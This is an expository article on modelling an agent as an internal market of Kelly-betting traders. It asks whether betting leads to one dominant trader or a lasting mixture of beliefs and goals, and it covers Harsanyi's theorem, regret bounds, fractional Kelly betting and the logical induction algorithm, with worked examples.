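# Agents as internal markets: whether betting among traders ends in one dominant trader or a lasting mixture of goals

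## Agents described as markets of traders

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses among actions based on its beliefs and preferences, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. The standard theory gives each agent a single set of beliefs and preferences. Some theorists instead describe an agent as a market, in which internal parts bet or bid against one another and their trading produces the agent's beliefs and choices. Parts gain wealth and influence over the agent when they do well, and lose them when they do badly. This raises the question of whether one part eventually takes control when the parts have different beliefs or goals.

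A trader is a part of the agent that holds beliefs, a strategy or a goal, and bets or bids with its own wealth. This wealth can be money or any other stock of influence that passes from losers to winners. A trader's wealth share is its fraction of the agent's total internal wealth. A subagent is a trader that has its own goals, not just forecasts.

In one example, an agent consists of two traders who bet on a claim that pays 1 dollar if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. One holds 75 percent of the wealth and gives rain a probability of 80 percent. The other holds 25 percent and gives rain 40 percent. The first will buy the claim below 80 cents and the second will sell it above 40 cents, so they trade at a price in between. Under the betting rule that theorists use most, that price is 70 cents, so the whole agent's probability of rain is 70 percent. This is closer to the richer trader's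 estimate because that trader has more to bet. If it rains, the richer trader gains at the other's expense, and its estimate will count for more in the next price.

### Expected utility and Harsanyi's theorem

The usual standard for a coherent agent is expected utility maximization. Such an agent assigns a number, called a utility, to every possible final outcome, and ranks uncertain prospects by their expected utility, the sum of the outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by its probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, show how to derive these utilities from preferences between gambles. If a banana is the best fruit, with utility 1, and a coconut is the worst, with utility 0, then someone who is indifferent between a strawberry and an even chance of banana or coconut has a utility of 0.5 for strawberries. The theory rests on four axioms: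 the agent can compare any two prospects, its rankings are transitive, mixing the same third prospect into two others does not reverse their order, and no outcome is so good or bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else.

The economist John Harsanyi worked out, for groups of people, what happens when several utilities have to share one agent. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) assumes that every member of a group maximizes expected utility, that the group as a whole does too, and that the group is indifferent between two prospects whenever all its members are. Under those assumptions, the group must maximize a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

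Gustafsson and Kowalczyk reach the result through an example with two people. Ann would like an apple, Bob would like a strawberry, and the group's utility is 0 when both get coconuts. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both get the fruit they like or both get coconuts. In another, the toss decides which of them gets the fruit they like while the other gets a coconut. Each person has an even chance of getting the fruit they like in either lottery, so both are indifferent between the lotteries, and by assumption the group is too. The lotteries must therefore have the same expected utility for the group, which means that its utility for pleasing both equals its utility for pleasing only Ann plus its utility for pleasing only Bob. A similar substitution shows that the group's utility for pleasing only Ann is Ann's own utility times a constant, her influence weight, and likewise for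 Bob.

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, also applies the argument to one individual's competing interests, and stresses that the same weights hold in every situation and under every plan. The result still holds approximately when the group departs slightly from its members' unanimous judgments. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a single number bounds those departures, the group's utility stays within half that number of some weighted sum.

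Harsanyi's weights are constant, but wealth in an internal market changes whenever a bet pays out. If a subagent's influence weight depends on its wealth, the agent maximizes a different weighted sum after each payout. This does not contradict the theorem, which also assumes, as Pitis makes explicit, that all the members and the group use the same probabilities. Traders who bet on forecasts violate that assumption, since they would have nothing to bet on if they agreed.

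### The Kelly rule

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers how much to stake when a gambler receives the results of baseball games over a private wire, with some errors, while bets are still open. Kelly chose the stakes that maximize the long-run growth rate of the gambler's wealth. Maximizing expected wealth would instead require staking everything on each game, and a gambler who did this forever would go broke with probability one, because a single loss leaves nothing to bet with.

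Suppose that exactly one of several outcomes x will occur, and that a claim paying 1 if x occurs costs q(x), with the prices adding up to 1. A trader gives x the probability p(x) and bets a fraction f(x) of its wealth on it. This buys f(x)/q(x) claims per unit of the trader's wealth, so if x occurs, that wealth is multiplied by f(x)/q(x). The fractions can add up to 1 without forcing the trader to take risks, because money bet in proportion to the prices comes back unchanged whichever outcome occurs.

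Over many rounds the factors multiply, so their logarithms add, and the average logarithm per round settles at its expected value. For the fastest growth the trader should therefore maximize

Σ p(x) ln( f(x)/q(x) ) = Σ p(x) ln f(x) − Σ p(x) ln q(x).

The last sum does not contain f, so prices do not affect the choice of fractions. The trader only has to maximize Σ p(x) ln f(x) while the fractions add up to 1. At the best split, shifting a cent from one outcome to another brings no gain, so the marginal return p(x)/f(x) is the same for every x. The fractions are then proportional to the probabilities, and since both add up to 1, f(x) = p(x). The trader bets a share of its wealth on each outcome equal to that outcome's probability. Kelly likewise found that his gambler ignores the posted odds, which affect only what the bets earn.

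*Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority* (Garrabrant, 2022) applies the rule to a bettor who has 100 dollars and is offered even odds on a coin with a 60 percent chance of heads. The bettor puts 60 dollars on heads and 40 on tails. Forty dollars on each side cancel, leaving a net bet of 20 dollars on heads. Garrabrant interprets the 60 dollars as belonging to the version of the bettor who will see heads and the 40 as belonging to the version who will see tails, which makes even one person a small market.

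A bettor who stakes everything on heads each time has a much higher expected wealth after ten flips, about 619 dollars against 148 for the Kelly bettor. All of that 619 comes from the chance of ten heads in a row, which has a probability of 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent, and leaves the bettor with 102,400 dollars. If any flip lands tails, the bettor has nothing. The Kelly bettor has 122 dollars after six heads and four tails.

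The rule explains the price of 70 cents in the example of the two traders who disagree about rain. If the agent's total wealth is 1, the richer trader has 0.75 and puts 80 percent of it, or 0.60, on rain. The poorer trader has 0.25 and puts 40 percent of it, or 0.10, on rain. The holders of rain claims collect the whole pot of 1 if it rains, so the claims together must cost what the traders staked on them, 0.70. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) proved in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that the price among Kelly bettors is always the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. After rain, the richer trader's share of the wealth rises from 75 to about 86 percent.

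Economists never fully accepted the Kelly rule of maximizing expected log wealth. In *A resource theory of gambling*, Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim (2025) recount the objection, which they trace mainly to Paul Samuelson, that the rule reflects one attitude to risk among many and that a rational person has no special reason to adopt it. Their own analysis partly accommodates this objection. They find that a gambler who has a finite number of bets and demands a given probability of success should set stakes proportional to p(x)^η · q(x)^(1−η), where the exponent η reflects the gambler's caution. The stakes follow the Kelly rule when η = 1 and match the prices q(x) when η = 0, in which case the gambler never gains or loses anything. Kelly also limited the rule's scope, noting that a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings should maximize his expected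 winnings on each bet.

Traders inside an agent differ from that gambler because they bet with their earlier winnings. Whatever a trader's initial attitude to risk, its influence after a thousand rounds depends on how its wealth has compounded. Samuelson's objection is a good one against telling people how to invest, but it has less force here, because the rule can describe which traders will still have influence even if it doesn't describe what a trader ought to want.

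### Dominance, lasting mixtures and path dependence

Comparing traders over the long run requires a measure of how wrong their forecasts are. The KL divergence is the average amount, in log units per observation, by which a forecaster's predictions fall short of the true probabilities. If p(x) now stands for the true probabilities and f(x) for the forecasts, the KL divergence is Σ p(x) ln( p(x)/f(x) ). It is zero when the forecasts are exactly right and positive otherwise. For a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time, a forecaster who gives heads 50 percent has a KL divergence of about 0.02, and one who gives heads 90 percent has about 0.31.

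These small numbers are growth rates. Arcos and colleagues write a Kelly bettor's long-run growth per round as the KL divergence of the prices minus the KL divergence of the bettor's own forecasts, so a trader's wealth grows when its forecasts are more accurate than the market's. The prices affect all traders equally, so they cancel when two traders are compared. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) shows that when traders keep their stakes constant, the logarithm of the ratio of two traders' wealth grows at the difference between their KL divergences. With a difference of two hundredths per flip, after 500 flips with 300 heads, a trader who gave heads 60 percent has multiplied its wealth about 23,600 times relative to one who gave heads 50 percent.

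A trader dominates when its share of the wealth tends to 1. In the market that Easley and colleagues analyse, with constant stakes, the trader with the lowest KL divergence dominates, if there is only one such trader. Its forecast can still be wrong. For example, if the only two forecasts for the 60 percent coin are 50 and 90 percent, the trader at 50 percent dominates. A trader can also lose all its wealth at once if it bets nothing on the outcome that occurs.

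In a lasting mixture, two or more traders keep influence indefinitely. The simplest case is two traders with identical forecasts. Their wealth always changes by the same factor, so each keeps its starting share of the wealth. This case also shows path dependence, which means that present choices or final wealth shares depend on the order of past events or on the starting distribution of wealth.

A lasting mixture of opinions and dependence on history often occur together but need not. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer (2020) simulated half a million people who watch a signal that is either on or off. Each person starts with a random opinion of how likely the signal is to be on, everyone learns from the same observations, and the true probability in each round equals the average opinion. Nobody bets in this version. Within about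 75 rounds almost all disagreement is gone, but the probability people agree on differs from run to run and can't be predicted without knowing the run's history.

### Beliefs, goals and the rules of the market

Observation can test a mixture of beliefs, but it may not be able to test a mixture of goals. If two subagents disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow, the weather will settle their bet. Suppose they agree on every forecast, but one wants the agent to spend its life at sea and the other wants it to farm. They place the same bets and earn the same returns, and no observation reveals that wanting the sea was a mistake.

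Betting among traders can end a mixture of goals. Suppose an agent's subagents disagree about whether to farm or go to sea, and their wealth determines what the agent does. If the subagent that favours the sea has slightly better weather forecasts, its share of the wealth tends to 1. The agent then goes to sea permanently because that goal happened to come with better forecasts, even though it has learned nothing against farming. How worrying this is depends on whether the market must use the same currency for forecasts and goals, and designers of such models have made different choices about this.

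An agent with several goals can fail to carry out the plan it prefers, which Pitis illustrates with a procrastinator who cares about both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today and loses half its value with each day's delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day's delay. In total, playing forever is worth 1.0, working forever 3.0, and playing today and working ever after 3.2. So the procrastinator plays today. The same calculation favors play again tomorrow and every day after, so the procrastinator ends up playing forever, the worst of these plans. To carry out the best plan, the agent has to remember that it has already had its day of play. A sensible mixture of goals may therefore require some dependence on the past.

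The rules that matter in a model of an internal market are what earns wealth, what wealth buys, and whether newcomers or subsidies are allowed. If only accurate forecasts earn wealth, goals compete through the forecasting skill of the traders that hold them, as the sea and the farm did. If traders also earn wealth by bringing the agent some reward, a goal that coincides with that reward has a direct advantage. What wealth buys matters because some purchases use it up. A trader that bets to move a price gets its stake back with a profit when it is right, but a subagent that pays for control of the agent's next action has spent the money and may have less influence over the following one.

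New traders can preserve a mixture that betting alone would have ended. In the main version of Bouchaud and Farmer's model, people trade claims on the signal, but newborns with random opinions replace those who die, so disagreement never ends. The market does not favour accurate traders, and prices follow the beliefs of the wealthiest, some of whom got rich from bold bets that happened to pay off.

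A subsidy is wealth that a trader receives by rule, regardless of its performance. Garrabrant finds one in cautious gamblers' common habit of betting half of what the Kelly rule recommends. Such a gambler behaves like two traders with equal wealth, one that bets on the gambler's own forecast and one that defers to the market by not betting. After a run of wins, the first trader should be richer, so the gambler should bet more than half the Kelly amount. A gambler who keeps betting half is in effect transferring part of the first trader's winnings to the second, and neither trader can take over while these transfers continue.

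## Kelly bettors forecasting one sequence

The simplest of these markets has a fixed set of traders who use the Kelly rule to bet on one sequence of events, such as repeated coin flips. Traders gain wealth by forecasting well, and wealthier traders have more influence on the price, which serves as the whole agent's forecast. Earlier studies of prediction markets had found that the price usually forecasts better than the average participant, and Beygelzimer and colleagues asked how it compares with the best participant.

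### Bayes' rule from betting

As in the example about rain, the price of a claim is the sum of the traders' stakes on it, which is their average belief, weighted by wealth. Trader i, with wealth share w_i, stakes w_i · p_i(x) on outcome x, so the price is q(x) = Σ w_i p_i(x). If x occurs, every dollar staked on it returns 1/q(x) dollars. After an outcome x, therefore,

new w_i = w_i · p_i(x)/q(x) = w_i · p_i(x) / Σ_j w_j p_j(x).

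This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. If an observer is sure that one of the traders has the true probabilities, and assigns prior probability w_i to trader i, then after seeing x the observer's probability for trader i equals that trader's new wealth share. The market as a whole therefore updates as a Bayesian would, even if no trader revises its own probabilities.

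### The regret bound

Log loss is a standard penalty for probability forecasts. A forecaster who gave probability p to what happened incurs a loss of ln(1/p), so confident mistakes get the largest penalties. Let L be the market's total log loss after any number of rounds, and let L_i be trader i's total over the same rounds. The market's regret relative to trader i is L − L_i.

Multiplying the factors p_i(x)/q(x) over all the rounds turns trader i's starting share w_i into w_i · e^(L − L_i). No trader can own more than all the wealth, so this product is at most 1. Taking logarithms gives the bound of Beygelzimer and colleagues:

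L ≤ L_i + ln(1/w_i).

With 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the market's total loss can exceed the best trader's by at most ln 100, or about 4.6, however many rounds they bet. The bound requires no assumptions about where the outcomes come from, so it holds even if an adversary picks them. It also holds if the traders change their forecasts every round. If the best trader starts with only a millionth of the wealth, the bound rises only to 13.8. But the bound only compares the market with the best trader, so if all the traders forecast badly, the market may too.

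Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 traders with equal starting wealth and fixed beliefs drawn at random between 0 and 1. The traders bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true probability of 0.5, and the price closely tracked the fraction of rounds in which the event had occurred. The event occurred in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and traders with beliefs near two thirds were then the richest. The spread of wealth across beliefs at that point matched a Beta distribution with parameters 11 and 6, which is what a Bayesian who initially considered every probability equally likely would believe after seeing the same 15 rounds.

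Even after 150 rounds, no single trader dominates when the traders' beliefs are so closely spaced. If half the rounds are successes, the corresponding Beta distribution implies that some 16 traders, whose beliefs lie within 8 percentage points of the price, hold about 95 percent of the wealth.

### Garrabrant's coin table

In *Tyranny of the Epistemic Majority*, Garrabrant works through one round of betting. He and two friends, Kelly and Marge, can bet either way on a coin at even odds. (This Kelly is not the inventor of the Kelly rule.) Garrabrant thinks heads has a 60 percent chance and Kelly thinks 10 percent. Marge knows little about coins but considers the other two equally likely to be right, so she gives heads 35 percent. The coin lands heads, and they prepare to bet again.

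| Bettor | Dollars | Probability of heads | Net bet | Dollars after heads | Next probability of heads | Next net bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garrabrant | 100 | 60% | 20 on heads | 120 | 60% | 24 on heads |
| Kelly | 100 | 10% | 80 on tails | 20 | 10% | 16 on tails |
| Marge | 200 | 35% | 60 on tails | 140 | 37/70, about 53% | 8 on heads |

Garrabrant and Kelly started with equal wealth, and Garrabrant now has six times as much. Six is also the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities they gave to heads. Marge, who updates by Bayes' rule, now thinks Garrabrant is six times as likely as Kelly to be right, so her next probability of heads is (6/7) · 0.6 + (1/7) · 0.1 = 37/70.

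The three bet against an outsider at even odds, but this changes only their total money. Garrabrant and Kelly together lose 60 dollars to the outsider, which leaves them 140. If they had bet only with each other, at their joint price of 35 cents, Garrabrant's share would have risen from one half to six sevenths, and six sevenths of 140 dollars is 120.

In both rounds, Marge's bet equals the net bet of the other two. A single Kelly bettor with several hypotheses thus behaves exactly like a group of Kelly bettors with one hypothesis each, so it doesn't matter whether we count them as one trader or several. Other betting rules lack this property. If everyone staked all their money on the outcome they thought more likely, Garrabrant's and Kelly's bets would cancel out, while Marge would bet 200 dollars on tails.

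Wealth can also change hands before anyone knows the outcome. *Kelly Betting as Bayesian Model Evaluation* (Beuoy, 2026) extends the price formula to traders who already hold bets and revise their forecasts during a game. At the start of the four quarters of a basketball game, Bob gives the home team an 80, 50, 50 and 80 percent chance of winning, while Alice gives it 50, 50, 80 and 80. The home team wins, and Bob and Alice get the same average score across the quarters under the usual scoring rules. But Alice reaches each new forecast a quarter before Bob, and if they start with equal wealth and bet against each other throughout, she ends up with 59 percent of their combined wealth. She would have the same share if the home team had lost, because two Kelly bettors who come to agree on a probability close out their bets at that price. A trader can therefore profit by predicting how the others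 will revise their forecasts, even if they all end up wrong.

### How fast one trader dominates

When a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, a trader who gives heads 0.6 gains on average about 0.020 log units per flip on one who gives 0.5, the difference between their KL divergences. A 100 to 1 lead in wealth is 4.6 log units, so reaching it typically takes about 230 flips. Even then, there is about a 6 percent chance that the trader at 0.5 is ahead.

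When two traders' beliefs differ only slightly, the more accurate one takes much longer to build a large lead, because its rate of gain is roughly proportional to the square of the difference. If the coin is fair, a trader who puts the probability of heads at 0.50 gains only 0.0002 log units per flip on one who puts it at 0.51, and typically needs about 23,000 flips to build a lead of 100 to 1.

Kets, Pennock and colleagues proved in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* that when the Kelly bettor whose belief has the lowest KL divergence from the truth dominates, the price tends to that trader's belief. This is not always the belief closest to the truth in percentage points. If two traders have beliefs of 0.3 and 0.8, the trader at 0.8 dominates only when the true probability is above about 0.561, which is higher than the midpoint of 0.55. At a true probability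 of 0.555, the trader at 0.3 dominates even though the other trader's belief is slightly closer.

Easley and colleagues proved that a trader keeps its share above some fixed level if and only if its total log loss never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. A trader can therefore converge on the true probability and still lose everything because it converges too slowly. If its excess loss grows even as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds, it eventually loses everything to a Bayesian whose finite list of hypotheses includes the truth.

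If two Bayesian traders both include the true probability among their hypotheses, both keep a share of the wealth permanently. Easley and colleagues simulated two such traders with equal starting wealth and a true probability of 0.7. One considered 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the other also considered 0.5. Each started with equal weight on all its hypotheses. The trader with fewer hypotheses gained an advantage early on, while both were learning.

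The equivalence that Marge's bets illustrate explains the lasting size of this advantage. The trader with three hypotheses acts like three smaller traders, each with a third of its wealth, and its rival acts like four, each with a quarter. In the end, only the smaller traders that believe 0.7 have any wealth left. They started with 1/6 and 1/8 of the total, so the final shares are 4/7 and 3/7. This lasting mixture depends on the traders' starting hypotheses and wealth, not on the order of the flips.

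### Ties

No trader dominates if the two most accurate traders are equally wrong. Suppose the coin is fair, and one trader gives heads a probability of 0.4 while the other gives it 0.6. Each head multiplies the ratio of the second trader's wealth to the first's by 1.5, and each tail divides it by 1.5. The logarithm of this ratio therefore rises or falls by 0.405 with equal probability. This is a random walk without drift, which returns to its starting point infinitely often with probability one, so the two traders keep overtaking each other forever.

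The two traders rarely have close to equal wealth, however. An excess of 12 heads over tails gives the trader at 0.6 more than 99 percent of the wealth, and after 10,000 flips the excess either way is typically around 100. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, calculated how often a Bayesian would remain undecided between these same two hypotheses about a fair coin. Since wealth follows Bayes' rule, their figures also apply to the traders. The chance that neither holds more than 99 percent is 27 percent after 1,000 flips, 9 percent after 10,000 and under 1 percent after a million. In any long run of flips, there is also about a 41 percent chance that one trader leads for more than nine tenths of it.

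Whether this counts as a lasting mixture depends on how survival is defined. Easley and colleagues say that a trader survives if its share stays above some fixed level, and neither trader's share does. Bottazzi and Giachini (2016), in *Far from the Madding Crowd*, require only that the share does not tend to zero, so both traders survive by their definition. An agent built this way would act on only one of the two beliefs at almost any moment, and which one would be random.

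An exact tie is a coincidence, but a near-tie can look like an exact tie for a long time. If the coin is fair and the traders' beliefs are 0.42 and 0.6, the trader at 0.42 eventually dominates. Yet Yang and Zhu found that after 1,000 flips there is still a 14.8 percent chance that the trader at 0.6 holds more than 99 percent of the wealth. The chance of such a misleading result stays above 1 percent until about 11,600 flips. This problem does not arise when both traders err in the same direction. If their beliefs are 0.40 and 0.42, for example, any frequency of heads above about 41 percent favors the better trader.

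A tie also makes the market's forecasts worse than they need to be. An equal mixture of 0.4 and 0.6 would give the fair coin's true probability, 0.5, but the price is nearly always close to one belief or the other. The market therefore loses about 0.02 log units per flip. The regret bound allows this loss because it compares the market only with individual traders, not with mixtures of them.

### Betting a fraction of the Kelly amount

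Many gamblers bet only a fixed fraction λ of the Kelly amount, either because full bets make their wealth too volatile or because they do not entirely trust their own beliefs. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that this is the same as betting the full Kelly amount on a different belief. Suppose a trader gives an event the probability p, and a claim on it costs less than that, at q. The trader's full Kelly stakes for and against the event partly cancel, which leaves a net bet of (p − q)/(1 − q) of its wealth on the event. At the fraction λ it bets

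λ(p − q)/(1 − q) = (p′ − q)/(1 − q), where p′ = λp + (1 − λ)q.

The trader acts as though its probability were p′, a blend of its own belief and the price. Giving the price some weight is usually wise. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports forecasting contest in which the simple average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants. They suggest that a trader learn the right fraction by treating itself and the market as two competing forecasters and shifting weight to whichever does better. By the regret bound, a trader who starts by weighting them equally can lose at most half its wealth.

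If all the traders bet the same fraction λ of their wealth, the price is still their average belief weighted by wealth. But if outcome x occurs, trader i's share of the wealth is now multiplied by 1 − λ + λ · p_i(x)/q(x), so even a trader who gave x no chance keeps a fraction 1 − λ of its wealth.

This makes recent observations count for more in the price, whereas a market of full Kelly bettors weights all observations equally. When Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated their simulation with λ = 0.2, the price kept fluctuating after the event's overall frequency had settled near 0.5. The price closely followed a discounted frequency, in which each observation loses 4 percent of its weight per round. With that discount, which they tuned by hand, an observation's weight halves every 17 rounds, and all past observations together carry no more weight than 25 new ones.

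The difference comes from how widely the wealthy traders disagree. When the event occurs, the price rises by λV/q, where V is the wealth-weighted variance of the traders' beliefs. Full Kelly betting concentrates wealth on traders who nearly agree, so V shrinks and each observation moves the price less than the last. Fractional betting leaves wealth more spread out, so recent events keep moving the price.

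A short memory is useful if the world changes. Suppose the traders are at 0.4 and 0.6 and bet the full Kelly amount, and the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time for 1,000 flips and 40 percent of the time afterwards. The trader at 0.4 then needs about another 1,000 flips to catch up. Instead of a short memory, Easley and colleagues propose that a Bayesian in this position add 1/t² to the weight of every hypothesis after round t and then rescale the weights. In a market, this would be a subsidy that prevents losing traders from becoming hopelessly poor. The payments shrink so quickly that the best trader still dominates if the coin's bias never changes.

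Fractional betting can also produce a lasting mixture instead of one dominant trader. Kets and colleagues simulated two traders betting on an event with a true probability of 0.6. One trader believed the probability was 0.3, and the other believed it was 0.8. When both bet the full Kelly amount, the trader who believed 0.8 ended up with all the wealth. When both bet a hundredth of that amount, both kept substantial wealth and the price averaged about 0.6.

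Bottazzi and Giachini proved that two such traders both survive when each of them, once nearly broke, tends to gain on the other. A poor trader can gain because its blended belief may be closer to the truth than the price is. In the earlier tie between 0.4 and 0.6, now with half-Kelly bets, if the trader at 0.6 has nearly all the wealth, the price is close to 0.6. The trader at 0.4 then bets as if its belief were 0.5, the true probability, and gains about 0.02 log units per flip on its rival. The random walk therefore tends to drift back toward the middle. For the traders at 0.3 and 0.8 in the simulation, the same condition is met at any shared Kelly fraction below about 0.85.

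Both traders can survive only if the truth lies between their beliefs. If both beliefs are too high or both too low, the trader closer to the truth dominates, and smaller bets only delay this. Copying the price can make the market less accurate. Bottazzi and Giachini calculated that a trader who adopts the previous price as its belief tends to gain wealth if it is too small to affect the price. But if its only rival has a fixed belief, the price converges to that belief, even if the copying trader began with the true probability.

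Kets and colleagues concluded that the survival of less accurate traders lets the price reflect the true probability. Bottazzi and Giachini found that this holds exactly only in the limit as the fraction of the Kelly amount that traders bet goes to zero, whereas practical bettors use fractions like a half or a quarter. In one of their examples, the true probability is 0.20, one trader believes it is 0.10 and the other 0.32, and both bet 96 percent of the Kelly amount. The price averages 0.319, which is further from the true probability than the belief of 0.10. But Bottazzi and Giachini also proved that, whenever both traders survive, the average price is more accurate than either belief as measured by KL divergence.

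In *Soft-Bayes*, Orseau, Lattimore and Legg (2019) study the same weight update as a forecasting algorithm and describe it as slowing down Bayes. They prove that its regret relative to any single forecaster is at most (1/λ) ln(1/w_i), so the bound at λ = 0.2 is five times as high as for full Kelly betting. But with a suitably small λ, the algorithm also does nearly as well as the best fixed mixture of forecasters. For the tie between 0.4 and 0.6 over a million flips, setting λ to about 0.0006 guarantees a total loss within about 2,400 log units of the equal mixture's, whereas full Kelly betting would typically lose about 20,000 more than that mixture. An agent should therefore let its parts bet heavily if it expects one of them to be right, and keep their bets small if it expects the truth to lie between them.

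### Traders that differ only in belief

The traders in this model may disagree about probabilities, but they all want more wealth and are equally patient. Their price forecasts how the coin will land, and their betting doesn't affect the outcome. An agent also has to choose what to do, but the model has no rule for turning wealth shares into a choice between goals.

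## The logical inductor

In the market of Kelly bettors, everyone bets on every flip, each flip settles the bets at once, and nobody joins later. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four co-authors, describes a different market, in which traders bet on mathematical sentences and can ignore as many as they like. A new trader enters every day, and some bets stay open forever because certain sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof.

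The theory is meant for agents that lack the time to work out everything that follows from what they know. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". If the sentence is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. Probability theory requires a sentence to be at least as probable as anything that implies it, so a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, even before calculating it. Someone who has not done the calculation would more sensibly give the sentence a probability of 10 percent.

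### Sentences, proofs and traders

A logical inductor sets prices every day for claims on sentences, and these prices again serve as the agent's probabilities. A deductive process, a kind of automatic theorem prover, runs alongside the market and adds proved sentences to a public list. In the standard example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters.

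A trader here is a program that produces a strategy each day, specifying how many claims on each sentence to buy or sell at any given prices. The program must be efficiently computable, meaning its running time on day n stays below some polynomial in n, such as n³ steps. It does not need to estimate which sentences are true. For example, one trader in *Logical Induction* compares the price of a sentence with the price of its double negation, then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one.

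Strategies must also vary continuously with prices. To see why, take a sentence χ that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader bought χ below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price, and the market could not settle on one. A continuous strategy that buys at one price and sells at a higher one must do neither at some price in between, so the market can always settle on a price for χ.

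### The no-exploitation criterion

A plausible world labels every sentence true or false in a way that respects the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agrees with the proofs published so far. A trader's holdings have a definite value in each plausible world, even if they include bets on sentences that are not yet settled. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and plausible worlds, its possible gains grow without bound while its possible losses stay bounded. A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

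Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one claim on it every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader exploits the market, because it has never risked more than 5 dollars and gains 50 cents a day from then on without end.

A trader can exploit the market without a proof of the sentences it bets on. Suppose "φ or ψ" has a proof but neither φ nor ψ does, and a trader buys ten claims on φ at 20 cents each and ten on ψ at 30 cents each, for 5 dollars in all. Once the deductive process proves "φ or ψ", at least ten of the twenty claims pay a dollar each in every plausible world. The trader is then at least 5 dollars ahead, and if the prices don't change, it can repeat the trade every day.

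This criterion implies that the price of every sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could earn at least 20 cents on each swing by buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that the limiting prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems priced at 1 and disprovable sentences at 0.

The market can also price theorems highly before they are proved. If a fast program lists theorems with very long proofs, the market's price for the nth theorem on day n tends to 1, however late the proof arrives. *Logical Induction* compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after checking enough of them.

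All these guarantees concern the long run. If every price on day 23 were replaced with zero, the market would still be a logical inductor, because traders can win only a finite amount from a single bad day. No computable rule can determine how long the price of a theorem will take to come close to 1, because a computer could use such a rule to decide whether any given sentence has a proof, which is known to be impossible.

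### How the algorithm sets prices

*Logical Induction* proves that logical inductors exist by constructing one from three parts, named Budgeter, TradingFirm and MarketMaker.

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars. In each plausible world, the trader has b dollars available, plus its gains or minus its losses so far in that world. If the day's trade could lose more than this in any plausible world, Budgeter shrinks the trade until it can't. If the trader's unshrunk trades had lost b dollars in some world that was plausible at the time, Budgeter stops the trader for good, even if a later proof rules that world out.

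TradingFirm goes through a list containing every efficiently computable trader and starts the kth one on day k. It runs a separate copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget b, multiplies that copy's trades by 2^(−k−b), and adds the results into one trade. The copies of the first trader have a combined weight of 1/2, those of the second 1/4, and so on.

MarketMaker then looks for prices at which this combined trade earns almost nothing. One way to adjust prices is to raise the price of each sentence by the number of claims the firm would buy, or lower it by the number it would sell, keeping every price between 0 and 1. Because strategies are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, if the firm trades at all, it buys only at a dollar and sells only at zero, so it cannot profit. At prices close enough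 to these, the firm can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world, and MarketMaker tries one set of fractions after another until it finds prices that meet this limit.

The firm therefore gains less than 1 dollar over all days. If some trader exploited the market, one of its budgeted copies would too, and the firm gets a fixed fraction of that copy's profits. The other copies' weighted losses total at most 2 dollars, so the firm's profits would grow without bound. Since they don't, no trader exploits the market.

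The same sums limit how much any trader can win. A copy's weighted gain cannot exceed 1 + 2 = 3 dollars, so its unweighted gain is at most 3 · 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of 1 dollar, this limit is 12 dollars for the first trader and 6,144 dollars for the tenth.

### Two traders and one sentence

Suppose the list begins with two traders who care about a single sentence φ. The first considers it 80 percent likely and, at price p, wants to hold 0.8 − p claims on it. The second considers it 30 percent likely and wants to hold 0.3 − p, where a negative number means it has sold claims. Each day, both traders buy or sell enough claims to reach the amount they want.

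On day 1 only the first trader is active. At 80 cents it wants no claims, so that is the price. The second joins on day 2, and the firm's combined demand is

½(0.8 − p) + ¼(0.3 − p) = 0.475 − 0.75p,

which is zero at a price of about 63 cents. The first trader buys a sixth of a claim and the second sells a third of one. These amounts cancel because the first has twice the weight. Both now hold what they want at that price, so it stays there. Neither can lose more than about 12 cents, and their budgets never come into play.

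Now suppose a proof of φ appears later. The first two traders ignore it. The third trader on the list buys 1 − p claims every day on any sentence with a proof, which now includes φ.

| Time | Price of φ | Held by first trader | Held by second trader | Held by third trader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 80 cents | 0 | not yet active | not yet active |
| From day 2 until the proof | 63 cents | 0.17 | −0.33 | 0 |
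| One day after the proof | 69 cents | 0.11 | −0.39 | 0.31 |
| Ten days after the proof | 92 cents | −0.12 | −0.62 | 1.73 |

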